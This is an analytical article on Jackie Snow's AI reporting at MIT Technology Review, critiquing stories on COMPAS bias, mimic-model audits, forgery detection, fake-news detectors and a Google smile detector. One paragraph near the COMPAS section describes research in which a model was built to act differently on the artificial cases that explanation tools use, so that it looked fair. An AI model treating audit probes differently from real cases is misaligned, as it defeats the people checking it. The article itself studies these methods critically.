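# Jackie Snow's coverage of artificial intelligence at MIT Technology Review, 2017–2018

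## Jackie Snow's job and the AI press of 2017 and 2018

Jackie Snow is a journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) around 2017 and 2018 for *MIT Technology Review*, a technology magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Snow's title there was associate editor for artificial intelligence. American newspapers were then running far more AI stories than they had a few years before, most often about business, and some reporters had begun to ask what happens to people when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or parole. The magazine often covered that question. In this period it reported on research into opaque algorithms and on companies' remedies for fake news and biased software, and it interviewed the political scientist Virginia Eubanks and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Other publications credit Snow with the Gebru interview and a story on detecting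 art forgeries. Copies of the magazine's stories often lack a byline, so it is unclear who wrote several of the others.

### Career and dates

Snow has a bachelor's degree from the University of California, San Diego, and a master's from the City University of New York's journalism school, according to Ahmed (2023), in *The Messenger hires Snow as AI/tech reporter*. Ahmed also lists an internship at *The Atlantic*, a job producing multimedia at John Jay College and a job as an associate video producer at the business magazine *Fast Company*. An early link to her later beat is a September 2015 episode on the New York radio station WNYC about Google software that had labelled a Black woman a gorilla. The station lists Snow on the episode but doesn't give her role.

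The news site The Messenger hired Snow as its AI and technology reporter in June 2023, and the business site Quartz has since listed Snow as a staff reporter. Snow's 2025 stories for Quartz, which the aggregator QOSHE indexes, cover topics from robotaxis to the electricity that AI data centres use.

The exact dates of Snow's magazine job are uncertain, and the staff profile is undated. Ahmed says Snow has freelanced since September 2014 and held the magazine job "previously". That cannot be right as it stands if Snow was writing for the magazine in 2017 and 2018; more likely, the freelance work went on around the staff job. Hakai Magazine's author page gives a better hint, listing ten pieces by Snow between 2015 and 2020 but none from late September 2017 to late August 2019. That gap would fit a staff job beginning in the autumn of 2017, but it is weak evidence because Snow also published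 nothing there for eight months earlier that year. The title "associate editor" does not show how much editing Snow did, and neither the profile nor the hiring notice names another writer's story that Snow edited.

### Hype, and the word "Terminator"

In the profile, Snow said her beat covered where AI is, where it is headed and "what's wrong with the hype around the technology". She also joked about one of her policies: "My stories don't have the word 'Terminator' anywhere near them." In the *Terminator* films, a computer network named Skynet turns on humanity, and the title had become shorthand for any story about machines that escape human control.

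A promise to cover where AI is and where it is headed could include almost any news in the field, even product launches. Criticism of hype is a narrower promise, and it can mean two things. A reporter may doubt that the technology works as well as its makers claim. MIT Technology Review's feature *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) did this at length, tracing nearly every recent advance to a single breakthrough three decades old. Or a reporter may accept that the technology works well enough to sell, and ask whom it hurts.

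In practice, the Terminator line rules out stories about AI as a threat to humanity, though taken literally it bans only a word. Snow was not the only person at the magazine to reject such stories. Bergstein (2017), the magazine's editor at large, introduced a special issue on AI that October by telling readers to expect "no doomsday scenarios of out-of-control AI or extreme joblessness". He thought such outcomes unlikely, for reasons the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave in the same issue. He also thought it unproductive to add AI to a list of fears that already included environmental catastrophe and international conflict. The first argument is a forecast that depends on Brooks's reasons. The second is weaker, since the existence of one danger has no bearing on the odds of another.

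Other people also contrasted fears of superintelligence with concerns about bias. MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots* reported that John Giannandrea, then Google's head of AI, saw "no technological basis" for thinking superintelligent machines were imminent and worried instead about biased data. A commentary in Fortune (2018) complained that *Terminator* scenarios distract from bias and from the field's lack of diversity. Both pieces treat the two subjects as competing for a fixed amount of attention. They may compete for space in a magazine with a limited number of pages, but the case for taking bias seriously does not depend on that. A reader could accept everything Giannandrea said about data and still disagree with him about superintelligence.

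MIT Technology Review appointed Gideon Lichfield as its new top editor in December 2017. He had been a fellow at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology. It is unclear whether his appointment changed the magazine's AI coverage.

### Bias and black boxes

The worry about bias comes from how machine-learning software is made. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software themselves. In machine learning, they supply a large set of examples, called training data, and a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs fit those examples. A program that screens job applicants, for instance, learns what makes a good applicant from the people the company hired before.

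A program that learns from unfair decisions will learn an unfair pattern. In NC State's *Talking About How We Talk About the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the researcher Allen Coin gives the example of hiring software that looks for applicants who resemble earlier successful ones. If managers favoured one sex or race, the software may do the same, even if its makers tried to remove the prejudice from the data. Such systematic differences in how an automated system treats or misjudges groups of people are called algorithmic bias.

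Bias is harder to find in a black box, a system whose reasoning outsiders cannot follow. Some systems are black boxes because their makers keep the workings secret, and publishing the workings would let outsiders follow the reasoning. One example is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some judges use its risk score in parole decisions. MIT Technology Review noted that Northpointe keeps the workings secret, but that the news organisation ProPublica had still found evidence of bias against minorities.

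It would do little for a system whose complexity makes it opaque. Will Knight, another writer at the magazine, examined this problem in a long feature in April 2017, *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*. Knight (2017) argued that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, should not spread to medical diagnosis or big financial decisions until its makers can understand it better. The magazine's Japanese edition later opened MIT Technology Review's 2018 collection *AI and bias* with a translation of the feature, which is still a clear account of the difficulty. A deep-learning system passes data through many layers of simulated neurons. Each neuron in the first layer takes in something simple, such as the brightness of one dot in a photograph, does a small calculation and passes the result on. The last layer gives the answer. During training, a procedure known as backpropagation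 compares the system's answers with the correct ones and adjusts calculations throughout the network to reduce the error. These small adjustments are spread over thousands of neurons, and an engineer who inspects them will not find a stated reason for any answer.

Knight's example from medicine is Deep Patient, a program that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built from the records of about 700,000 people. Knight reported that it predicted disease very well without expert instruction. It was surprisingly good at anticipating even schizophrenia, which doctors find notoriously hard to predict. Joel Dudley, who led the team, could not explain how it did this. A doctor who wanted to change a patient's drugs based on such a prediction would have nothing to check it against.

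Knight's feature and the bias stories overlap here, though they start from different questions. Knight wanted to know whether anyone, including the engineers, can understand the machine. The bias stories are about whether it treats one group worse than another, which an outsider can sometimes establish from the results alone, as ProPublica did. The Japanese collection covers both questions. Its nine articles, which the magazine first ran between April 2017 and April 2018, deal with topics including crime prediction, discrimination by search engines and an attempt by the chipmaker Nvidia at explainable AI. One reports new research on exposing bias in black boxes, which the next section discusses. Within a year, the magazine had enough material on bias and explanation to sell as a separate collection. The contents page has no bylines, so it doesn't show how much of the volume Snow wrote.

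### Framing

Two reporters can agree on every fact about COMPAS and still leave readers with different ideas of what is wrong, because they frame the story differently. A story's framing is what it presents as the problem, its cause and its remedy, and whom it quotes. The first three parts come from the communication scholar Robert Entman. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) uses his definition, in which to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them stand out, so as to promote a "problem definition, causal interpretation, moral evaluation, and/or treatment recommendation". The choice of speakers matters because the people a reporter quotes usually supply the problem, cause and remedy.

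*Forget Killer Robots* presents the problem as biased decisions in medicine, law and other fields, and the cause as hidden bias in training data, which gets worse as companies sell easy-to-use machine learning systems to customers with little technical knowledge. The remedies it offers are openness about data, better tools and tutorials, and models that people can inspect. It quotes Giannandrea, a second Google researcher and a computer science professor at the University of Illinois, all speaking at a conference that Google organised. Google was itself selling such systems, as the story points out. The story quotes nobody whom COMPAS had scored. None of this makes it wrong, but a story that began with a prisoner denied parole would probably have found a different cause, and perhaps a remedy other than better data.

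### What the rest of the press was doing

Several groups of researchers have counted newspaper articles about AI from 2017, 2018 and earlier years, and their figures give some idea of the press coverage that surrounded Snow's work.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers the longest period. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016, extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mention AI or robots, and paid three people to label each one. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, and Snow's Terminator joke is a response to that trend. The fear was still rare, with only 231 mentions in thirty years. The list of concerns given to the labellers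 included lost jobs, killer drones, cyborg soldiers and machines without ethics, but not software that discriminates.

Chuan and colleagues extended the count into Snow's time with a sample of 399 articles from five American newspapers, published between January 2009 and September 2018. Business and the economy was the main topic of about 35 per cent of the articles. Threats from AI were the main topic of 34 articles, or roughly one in twelve, and ethics was the main topic of 25. People from companies appeared as sources in 65 per cent of the articles, and scientists in 29 per cent. But the share of articles that touched on ethics at all rose from 8 per cent in 2017 to 27 per cent in 2018. Most of these only mentioned a general worry about privacy or misuse, often in the opening or closing paragraph.

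By these numbers, doomsday stories seem to have been a small part of the coverage. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a smaller study from the University of Delaware, suggests otherwise. It covers three newspapers and a cable news network, and finds that "runaway science" was one of the two most common frames, along with "social progress", though most coverage was positive. The two results may be compatible, because an article about a new product can also allude to Frankenstein.

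British coverage focused even more on companies. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford studied eight months of AI reporting in six outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles centred on new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. A third used industry sources, six times as many as used government sources and nearly twice as many as used academics. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists rarely asked whether an AI product was the best answer to the problem it was supposed to solve. Algorithmic bias came up mostly in left-leaning outlets.

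*AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) gives the fullest count of the ethics stories. It covers 254 English-language articles on the ethics of AI, all published before mid-October 2018 and just over half of them in 2018. The most common issue was prejudice, with 57 articles, followed by privacy with 55 and transparency with 45. Fourteen of the transparency articles also dealt with prejudice, the pairing on which the Japanese collection is based. The tone was mostly neutral, and the researchers judged the coverage realistic but shallow, with only 28 articles mentioning any ethical theory or principle. Coin was struck by how often reporters referred to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

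By 2018, algorithmic bias was the most popular topic within AI ethics, and AI ethics was a growing minority of AI news. More reporters shared Snow's beat than the profile's tone suggests. In-depth reporting and sources from outside the companies were scarcer than coverage of the topic itself.

Yarden Katz, a researcher at Harvard, saw problems beyond sourcing. In *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Katz (2017) argued that technology companies had relabelled the statistical analysis of big data as "AI". Katz showed that use of the term surged after "big data" was already popular, and listed eleven academics whom companies had recruited to run AI laboratories. Katz also cited Snow's employer, MIT Technology Review, as an example of credulous coverage because it had named reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) a breakthrough technology, although the standard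 textbook dated from the 1990s. The surge in the term's use fits Katz's argument, but it would look much the same if researchers had adopted the term because their methods had begun to work, and Katz admits that the reasons for the label's appeal are hard to determine.

Katz also argues that once courts use software in sentencing, a grievance against the courts can turn into a technical question about the software, and that the language of "bias" and "algorithmic accountability" encourages this. A journalist who avoids references to the Terminator may still expose an unfair risk score without mentioning who goes to prison and why. The test for bias reporting is whether it blames the data or the institution that uses it.

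### Since then

Americans were uneasy about AI well before chatbots. In a 2017 Pew survey that Chuan and colleagues cite, 76 per cent worried that robotics and AI would increase inequality. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Roe and Perkins examined 671 British headlines from the first five months of 2023. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, they found a complex, "at times paradoxical" picture of the technology. Snow's own subjects have also changed. In March 2025 Snow wrote for *Fast Company* about a watchdog that tracks AI firms backing away from their safety pledges, and in June for Quartz about technology companies that drop safety policies to win Pentagon contracts. The Quartz story's summary, as reproduced by QOSHE, describes everyday AI turning "into weapons systems". Snow was covering AI weapons as business news nine years after Fast and Horvitz had grouped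 killer drones with cyborg soldiers and Skynet as fears about the future.

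## Two research stories about opaque algorithms

In November 2017 MIT Technology Review ran two stories about black-box software, one on risk scores for borrowers and criminal defendants and the other on forged drawings. In both cases the researchers had used a readable model alongside an opaque one, and the magazine presented this as a way to understand the opaque model. The papers support that interpretation fairly well for the risk scores but hardly at all for the drawings.

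### Copying a risk score

MIT Technology Review published *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias in "Black Box" Algorithms* on 7 November 2017. The only name on the page is Siobhan Gallagher, which may be a picture credit, so Snow's authorship is unconfirmed. The article is about a method that Sarah Tan of Cornell University had worked on as an intern at Microsoft.

*Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for checking risk scores whose owners keep the formula secret. Reverse engineering these scores is difficult because an outsider rarely has all the inputs and cannot tell how close a reconstruction is to the original. The method needs only a data set that records the score the black box gave each person and what that person later did.

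They first trained a readable model, called the mimic model, to predict the score from characteristics such as age and number of past convictions. They then trained a second model of the same kind, on the same characteristics, to predict what really happened, such as a new offence or a default. They compared the two models. If being Black raises the predicted score by more than it raises the predicted chance of reoffending, the black box is overrating the risk of Black defendants.

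Both models are readable because each prediction is the sum of a constant, a separate contribution from each characteristic, and corrections for certain pairs of characteristics. Plotting the contribution of age, for example, shows how being 19 affects the score. Because the two models use different units, the team rescaled the contributions before comparing them, and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for each difference. An interval that excludes zero counts as evidence of bias.

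Tan's team included race and sex as inputs to both models, even where the black box may not use them. Leaving race out mainly makes bias harder to find, because income, education and employment carry much of the same information.

The team also tested the method on cases where they knew the answer. They split the defendants at random, raised the scores of one half by a point and lowered the scores of the other half by a point, and the comparison detected the difference. A second test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The department had said its model used eight of the sixteen available variables. The mimic model, trained on all sixteen, gave almost no weight to the other eight.

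### Loans and defendants

That second test supports the finding about LendingClub, a company that arranges loans between individuals. The team studied 42,506 of the company's loans from 2007 to 2011. MIT Technology Review reported that LendingClub's model probably ignored the applicant's income and the purpose of the loan. Ignoring income might make sense, since applicants report their own and can lie about it. But purpose is a useful predictor, because loans to small businesses are much riskier than loans for weddings. The finding is an odd example for a story about bias, since it suggests that the model neglected useful information but doesn't show the company treating any group unfairly.

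The other example was COMPAS, Northpointe's program for predicting reoffending. For defendants between 20 and 70, the mimic and the outcome model largely agreed about age. They disagreed about 18- and 19-year-olds, whom COMPAS apparently rated as low risk even though the youngest defendants had the highest risk in the outcome data. COMPAS also seemed to overrate the risk of Black and Native American defendants and underrate that of white defendants. It overrated women's risk and underrated men's. Past convictions counted about equally in both models.

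The COMPAS results are much less reliable than the LendingClub ones. The mimic's typical error was 0.23 on LendingClub's scale of 0 to 6, but about 2 points on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10. Given how widely the scores vary, the mimic accounts for about 97 per cent of the variation in LendingClub's scores but only about half of the variation in COMPAS's. Missing data is a likely reason. The public records gave Tan's team six characteristics per defendant, while Northpointe uses the answers to 137 questions, according to BU Today's *Are Computer-Aided Decisions Actually Fair?*. The mimic's race effect for COMPAS could therefore partly reflect answers that the team never saw. The second model reduces this risk somewhat, because a missing answer that predicts reoffending should show up in its race effect too. Tan's team said only that the differences raised questions about COMPAS that deserved further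 investigation.

### Two definitions of fairness

The COMPAS records came from ProPublica's investigation of the program. For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but it more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants high risk, against 23.5 per cent of the white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7 per cent of the white defendants low risk, against 28.0 per cent of the Black ones.

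Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same for both races. According to BU Today, the company found that about the same fraction of Black and white defendants with any given score went on to reoffend, a property known as calibration.

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. A program assesses the risk of reoffending in two groups of 100 people each. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people it flags as high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those it does not flag. A flag therefore means the same in both groups, as Northpointe's definition requires. But the program flags 50 people in group A and only 20 in group B.

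| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, do not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (about 6%) |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, and the program misses half of group B's reoffenders. ProPublica found the same pattern in Broward County. The pattern comes from the groups' different reoffending rates, 50 per cent in A and 32 per cent in B. A court could equalize the rates of wrongful flags by setting a higher threshold for group A, but a flag would then indicate a higher risk in A than in B. An imperfect predictor can pass both tests if the groups reoffend at the same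 rate, so BU Today's statement that any such predictor must fail one of them is too strong.

Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) traced the dispute to "a subtle ethical question" about what it means for an algorithm to be fair. Judges need a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is what calibration provides. But a defendant who will stay out of trouble has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly flagged, and calibration does not equalise that chance.

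ProPublica had a second argument, which the arithmetic above does not address. After adjusting for criminal history, later offences, age and sex, its reporters found that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to receive a higher score. Tan's comparison is more like this test than the comparison of error rates. Some researchers, including Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, rejected the bias finding altogether. Lowenkamp worked for the office that administers the federal courts.

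### What the magazine told its readers

The magazine's story describes both models and notes that they are not exact replicas, but it never explains that the evidence of bias lies in the difference between them. It also oversells Tan's method, which only detects bias. The headline says the research aims to "solve" bias, and the text says it may "mitigate" the problem. The story describes ProPublica's subjects as people sentenced with help from COMPAS, but they were people arrested in a county where, according to Angwin and colleagues, the scores helped set bond.

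The story reports that COMPAS was probably biased for "some age and racial groups", but not that the age bias favoured teenagers. It also leaves out the results for women, the Chicago test and the size of the mimic's errors. The most serious omission is Northpointe's defence. The story notes that COMPAS does not use race and then that ProPublica found racial bias anyway, as if that settled the matter. The company's reply was more than a year old by November 2017, as were the Post article and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), a theoretical paper by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. One sentence on the two definitions would have changed what readers concluded.

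The story's one outside expert was Brendan O'Connor of the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, who had published on bias in language software but was not a specialist in criminal justice. He thought approximate models were a reasonable way to gain insight into a system when a company will not explain it. The story doesn't quote Tan, Northpointe, LendingClub or anyone with a risk score.

That choice of speaker fits the rest of the framing, which presents biased decisions as the problem, biased data and secrecy as the causes, and a better tool for researchers as the remedy. Nobody suggests that a court might refuse to use a score it cannot inspect. ProPublica framed the same program differently. Its article opens with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle, and Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden high risk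 and Prater low. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

### COMPAS since 2017

Recent work has confirmed the arithmetic but questioned the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right, given the groups' different reoffending rates.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute what those rates measure. They point out that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested, but not for who commits crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily, part of the gap in "reoffending" comes from policing, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to a biased record. The arithmetic still holds, but calibration becomes a weaker defence. The same objection applies to Tan's second model, which learned from the same records.

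Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also used causal methods, which are meant to determine whether race itself raises a score or is only correlated with something else that does. They found racial bias in the COMPAS data and more of it in the predictions of models trained on that data. They describe ProPublica's records as the program's training data, which is doubtful because the finished program had already scored the people in them. The result is therefore better evidence about models of this type than about Northpointe's own. They also argue that making such a model fairer need not reduce its accuracy in any way that matters, if it only becomes worse at predicting biased arrests. COMPAS also had little accuracy to lose, since it is right about 65 per cent of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

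There is also more reason now to distrust readable explanations of opaque models. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how Slack and colleagues, using recidivism data, got two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, to show a biased model as fair. Those tools test a model on artificial cases, and a dishonest owner can design the model to treat those cases differently. Tan's mimic learned from scores that real defendants had received, so it would be harder to fool this way.

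A team from Boston University and MIT tried a practical way around the conflict. According to BU Today, their method identifies the people whom a program cannot judge fairly and sends their cases to a different system. This balances the errors among the remaining people, but the team was still unsure what it would mean for those whose cases were sent elsewhere.

Northpointe is now called Equivant. Researchers still use its program to test new measures of fairness, as in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025). That paper gives ProPublica's racial gap as 45 per cent versus 28 per cent, apparently by pairing figures from two different comparisons.

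### Judging a drawing by its strokes

Snow wrote the forgery story, "This AI Can Spot Art Forgeries by Looking at One Brushstroke", according to Mind Matters' *AI Can Detect Art Forgery—and That's Not All*. The research behind it builds on Pictology, a method for telling an artist's spontaneous strokes from an imitator's more inhibited ones. Maurits Michel van Dantzig devised the method for people to use by eye.

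In *Picasso, Matisse, or a Fake?* (2017), Elgammal, Kang and Den Leeuw turned the idea into software. They collected 297 line drawings and prints, including 130 by Picasso, 77 by Matisse, 36 by Egon Schiele and 18 by Modigliani. A program divided these into 80,090 strokes. Where lines crossed, it treated the path that bent least as a single stroke. The researchers ignored subject and composition, which forgers copy, and analysed the strokes in two ways.

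One was a recurrent neural network, which takes in a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier items. The software cut small square patches along the middle of each stroke and fed them to the network in order, so the summary could capture how tone and shape changed from end to end. The network learned during training which changes mattered. For the other method, the researchers chose the features themselves, such as the shape of the outline, its curvature, and the stroke's thickness and length. A conventional classifier then learned to separate one artist's strokes from other artists' strokes.

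The software judged a whole drawing by combining the results for its strokes, in the simplest version by majority vote. With both methods together, it correctly classified about 77 to 86 per cent of strokes and 79 to 84 per cent of drawings in tests that mixed pen, pencil, etching and other techniques. MIT Technology Review rounded this to "around 80 percent", which is fair. But the story says the researchers could identify artists, when the software did the easier task of answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a drawing was a Picasso.

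For such questions, 80 per cent accuracy can be very good or very poor, depending on the share of drawings by the artist. Only 36 of the 297 drawings were by Schiele, so a program that always answered "not Schiele" would be right 88 per cent of the time, more often than the researchers' system. Always answering "not Picasso" would be right 56 per cent of the time, compared with almost 83 per cent for the system.

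### Every fake, from one stroke?

The researchers also paid five artists to make 83 drawings in the style of Picasso, Matisse and Schiele, and kept these drawings out of the training data. Snow reports that the system caught the forgeries "in every instance, simply by looking at a single stroke".

The paper does not support that. Elgammal and colleagues judged each fake by combining the results for all the strokes in the drawing. The drawings in their collection of genuine works averaged about 270 strokes. The story seems to have merged two separate findings, that the system could classify single strokes fairly well and that it could detect all the fakes from whole drawings.

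The combined method caught all 83 fakes when the researchers trained it on every technique together. When they trained it only on ink drawings, it caught four or five of the 24 fake Picassos, depending on how it counted the votes. With pencil drawings alone, it caught 11 or 12 of the 20 fake Schieles. The hand-chosen features alone caught all 24 fake Picassos and all 20 fake Schieles. The researchers suspected that the neural network had too little data to learn from in these narrower tests. The story calls the combined method powerful but doesn't mention the narrower tests.

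The system "caught" a fake Picasso whenever it answered "not Picasso", so a program that rejected everything would also score 100 per cent. A buyer would need to know how often the system rejects genuine Picassos, but the published results do not separate that mistake from accepting other artists' work as Picasso's.

Quartz's *This AI algorithm probably means the end of high-end art forgeries* avoided the single-stroke claim but made stronger ones, reporting "100% accuracy" and "foolproof results", again without the ink-only failures. The headline also names the wrong market. Elgammal and colleagues were interested in drawings that sell for a few thousand dollars or less, because laboratory tests can cost more than the work is worth and forgers take advantage of that. Quartz did disclose that Artrendex, an art analytics company, was involved. Snow's story names only Rutgers University and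 a Dutch restoration studio, although Elgammal and Kang both listed Artrendex as an affiliation in the paper. Her story should have disclosed that the researcher praising the system worked for a company in that business.

### What the network was looking at

Snow presented the research partly as a step towards explaining black boxes. According to the story, the difference between the two methods probably shows that the network relied on how hard the artist pressed along the stroke. Eric Postma of Tilburg University, the outside expert, thought this might be the most promising part of the work.

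It is also the part with the least evidence. Elgammal and colleagues designed the network to capture variations in tone, but they report no experiment on which variations it used. They found that the network and the hand-chosen features together usually classified strokes better than either alone, and inferred that each picks up something the other misses. The explanation in the story may have come from an interview. Either way, the classifier that used the hand-chosen features was not a mimic model, because Elgammal's team trained it on the artists' names and it would have come out the same without the network. Tan's team trained their mimic on the black box's own scores, so its contents are evidence about the black box.

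Postma was well qualified to comment, having worked for more than a decade on detecting forgeries by computer, but also had a stake in the field. Snow repeats the complaint that art historians have been slow to accept such techniques, without including an art historian's response. The story presents software as the solution to the cost and difficulty of laboratory tests, and its sources are one of the software's inventors and a scientist in the same field. Snow did report that the method is useless for paintings with invisible brushstrokes, and that the team planned to try Impressionist works next.

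Art historians have since found uses for AI that have little to do with forgery. Mind Matters quotes a report in *Nature* by David Adam about the scholar Elizabeth Honig, who has a database of paintings by the Brueghel family. Software found the same windmills, lions and dogs in different pictures, sometimes flipped, which helped Honig work out how painters in the workshops divided the work.

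## Three stories about company fixes: fake news, smile detection and audits

Between December 2017 and May 2018, MIT Technology Review reported on three fixes offered by companies: a start-up's fake-news detector, a Google smile detector meant to work better across races, and a consultancy's audits of algorithms for bias. Industry announcements dominated AI news at the time, so it matters whether the magazine tested each company's claim or just repeated it. It is not confirmed that Snow wrote all three stories, and the one on audits may be by another writer.

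### A detector for fake news

*Can AI Win the War Against Fake News?* (December 2017) begins by suggesting that false content is so common online that people have little hope of coping with it themselves, and that machines "will have to save us". Its first example is AdVerif.ai, software from an Israeli start-up of the same name.

The computer scientist Or Levi headed the three-person start-up, according to Kabir's *EU Enlists AI Startup in Fight Against Fake News* (2018). It sold its software to advertisers who did not want their ads to appear beside fake news. Fake stories would earn less if enough advertisers stayed away, and The Next Web's *Why AI and advertisers should team up to fix fake news* (2018) recommends hitting the publishers "in their wallets". The start-up said the European Union was using its software to look for pro-Kremlin disinformation.

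Many fake-news detectors of the time classified stories by their style, using patterns learned from true and false examples. Science News' *People are bad at spotting fake news. Can computer programs do better?* describes one program, by Horne and Adali, that classified stories correctly 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. A team led by Verónica Pérez-Rosas compared 240 genuine articles with 240 invented ones. The invented articles used more adverbs and more positive language, and expressed more certainty.

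None of those features makes a story false. Honest reporting can show enthusiasm too, and a careful liar can avoid it by writing drily. Levi admitted to Make Tech Easier that AdVerif.ai had a similar weakness. It had no database of common facts, so it might not flag a story that called New York the capital of Uganda. The next version was supposed to check statements against trusted sources such as Wikipedia.

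The company nevertheless claimed an accuracy of nearly 90 per cent, according to NBC News' *Fake news is still a problem. Is AI the solution?*. As with the forgery software, the figure means little without knowing what share of the cases are fake. Suppose 50 stories in every 1,000 are fake, and the software is right 90 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 45 of the fakes but also flag 95 genuine stories, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. An advertiser might accept that because it has plenty of other pages to advertise on, but a social network that deleted every flagged story could not.

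AdVerifai, as the company later spelled its name, quotes a hands-on test of the demo on its press page. The software recognised The Onion as satire, labelled stories from Breitbart unreliable and right-wing, and called Cosmopolitan "left". The page credits the test to Business Insider, whose article may be a reprint of the magazine's. If so, the magazine did try the product. But a program could label such well-known publications correctly from a list of names, without judging the stories. VentureBeat's *Researchers develop AI that distinguishes between satire and fake news* (2019) reports that the company was still working on satire two years later, with George Washington University and Amazon.

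Levi's Uganda example contradicts the magazine's opening line. Software that cannot recognise a false statement may help people sort stories, but it cannot replace those people. Fact-checkers made this point at the time. One, writing in Popular Science, complained of hopeful coverage of AI fixes and argued that checking facts takes a sense of context, irony and sarcasm. Another, Babakar, told Quartz that automated checking could match a repeated claim with the evidence and let readers decide, but was unsuited to sorting whole web pages into true and false. VentureBeat later covered MIT research into how factually true articles could fool the detectors.

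Newer software can do more than measure style. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes researchers' hopes for systems that summarise text and verify claims, abilities AdVerif.ai lacked in 2017. The experts it cites still say nobody should use such tools without human supervision.

### Google's smile detector

The magazine's second December story covered a Google paper, *Improving Smiling Detection with Race and Gender Diversity* (2017). Ryu, Mitchell and Adam noted that face software works better for some groups than for others, and suspected that a program would recognise smiles more accurately if it first learned how faces differ by race and gender.

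Their method relies on transfer learning, which reuses what a network has learned from one task for another. They began with a network trained to recognise individual faces. They then used photographs of celebrities to train a classifier, built on that network, to sort faces into four racial subgroups and two genders. To keep the largest groups from dominating, they limited each combination of race and gender to about 25,000 pictures and repeated pictures from the smallest groups.

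The smile detector uses the numbers from one of this classifier's last hidden layers, not its final prediction of anyone's race or gender. Those numbers represent the features that help the classifier tell groups apart. The researchers combined them with features from the face-recognition network and trained a small new network on both to detect whether a person is smiling. Nobody had to label the people in the smile photographs by race, which the researchers considered better for privacy.

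The best version used the race features alone and correctly classified 90.96 per cent of the faces in Faces of the World, a public test set. Without those features, the same detector scored 90.57 per cent. Ryu and colleagues also gave results for each subgroup but deliberately withheld the subgroups' names. The shares are estimates from their software.

| Group | Share of training faces | Accuracy without race features | Accuracy with race features |
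|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | 8% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Subgroup 2 | 48% | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| Subgroup 3 | 11% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Subgroup 4 | 15% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Other | 19% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The largest group gained most, and the two groups with the lowest accuracy gained nothing. The gap between the best and worst groups therefore grew slightly, from 6.1 to 6.3 percentage points, although the gap between men and women narrowed. The researchers acknowledged the lack of progress for Subgroup 1. They thought they had too few pictures of its members, and that the method might not work for groups below some minimum size. This is a serious limitation, because the groups that most need help are often the ones with the least training data.

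The overall gain reported in the paper was also small, at 0.13 percentage points over the previous best system, or about four of the 3,086 test faces. The race features themselves accounted for a net gain of 12 faces. The researchers call that statistically significant and report a value of 15.1 from McNemar's test, but the test cannot give a value above 12 for a net change of 12 faces. Either they ran the test on other data or the figure is wrong.

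The magazine made the gain sound more than ten times larger. It reported a 1.5 per cent improvement over the previous best, according to Biometric Update's *Google improves smile recognition algorithm accuracy with demographic classifiers*. The number probably comes from comparing Google's result with that of the winner of a 2016 competition. The winner had scored about 89.3 per cent, and Google's version with both race and gender features scored 90.86, 1.5 points higher. But another team had already beaten the winner's score. Google's paper made the more modest claim, so the magazine neither tested the company's figure nor reported it accurately.

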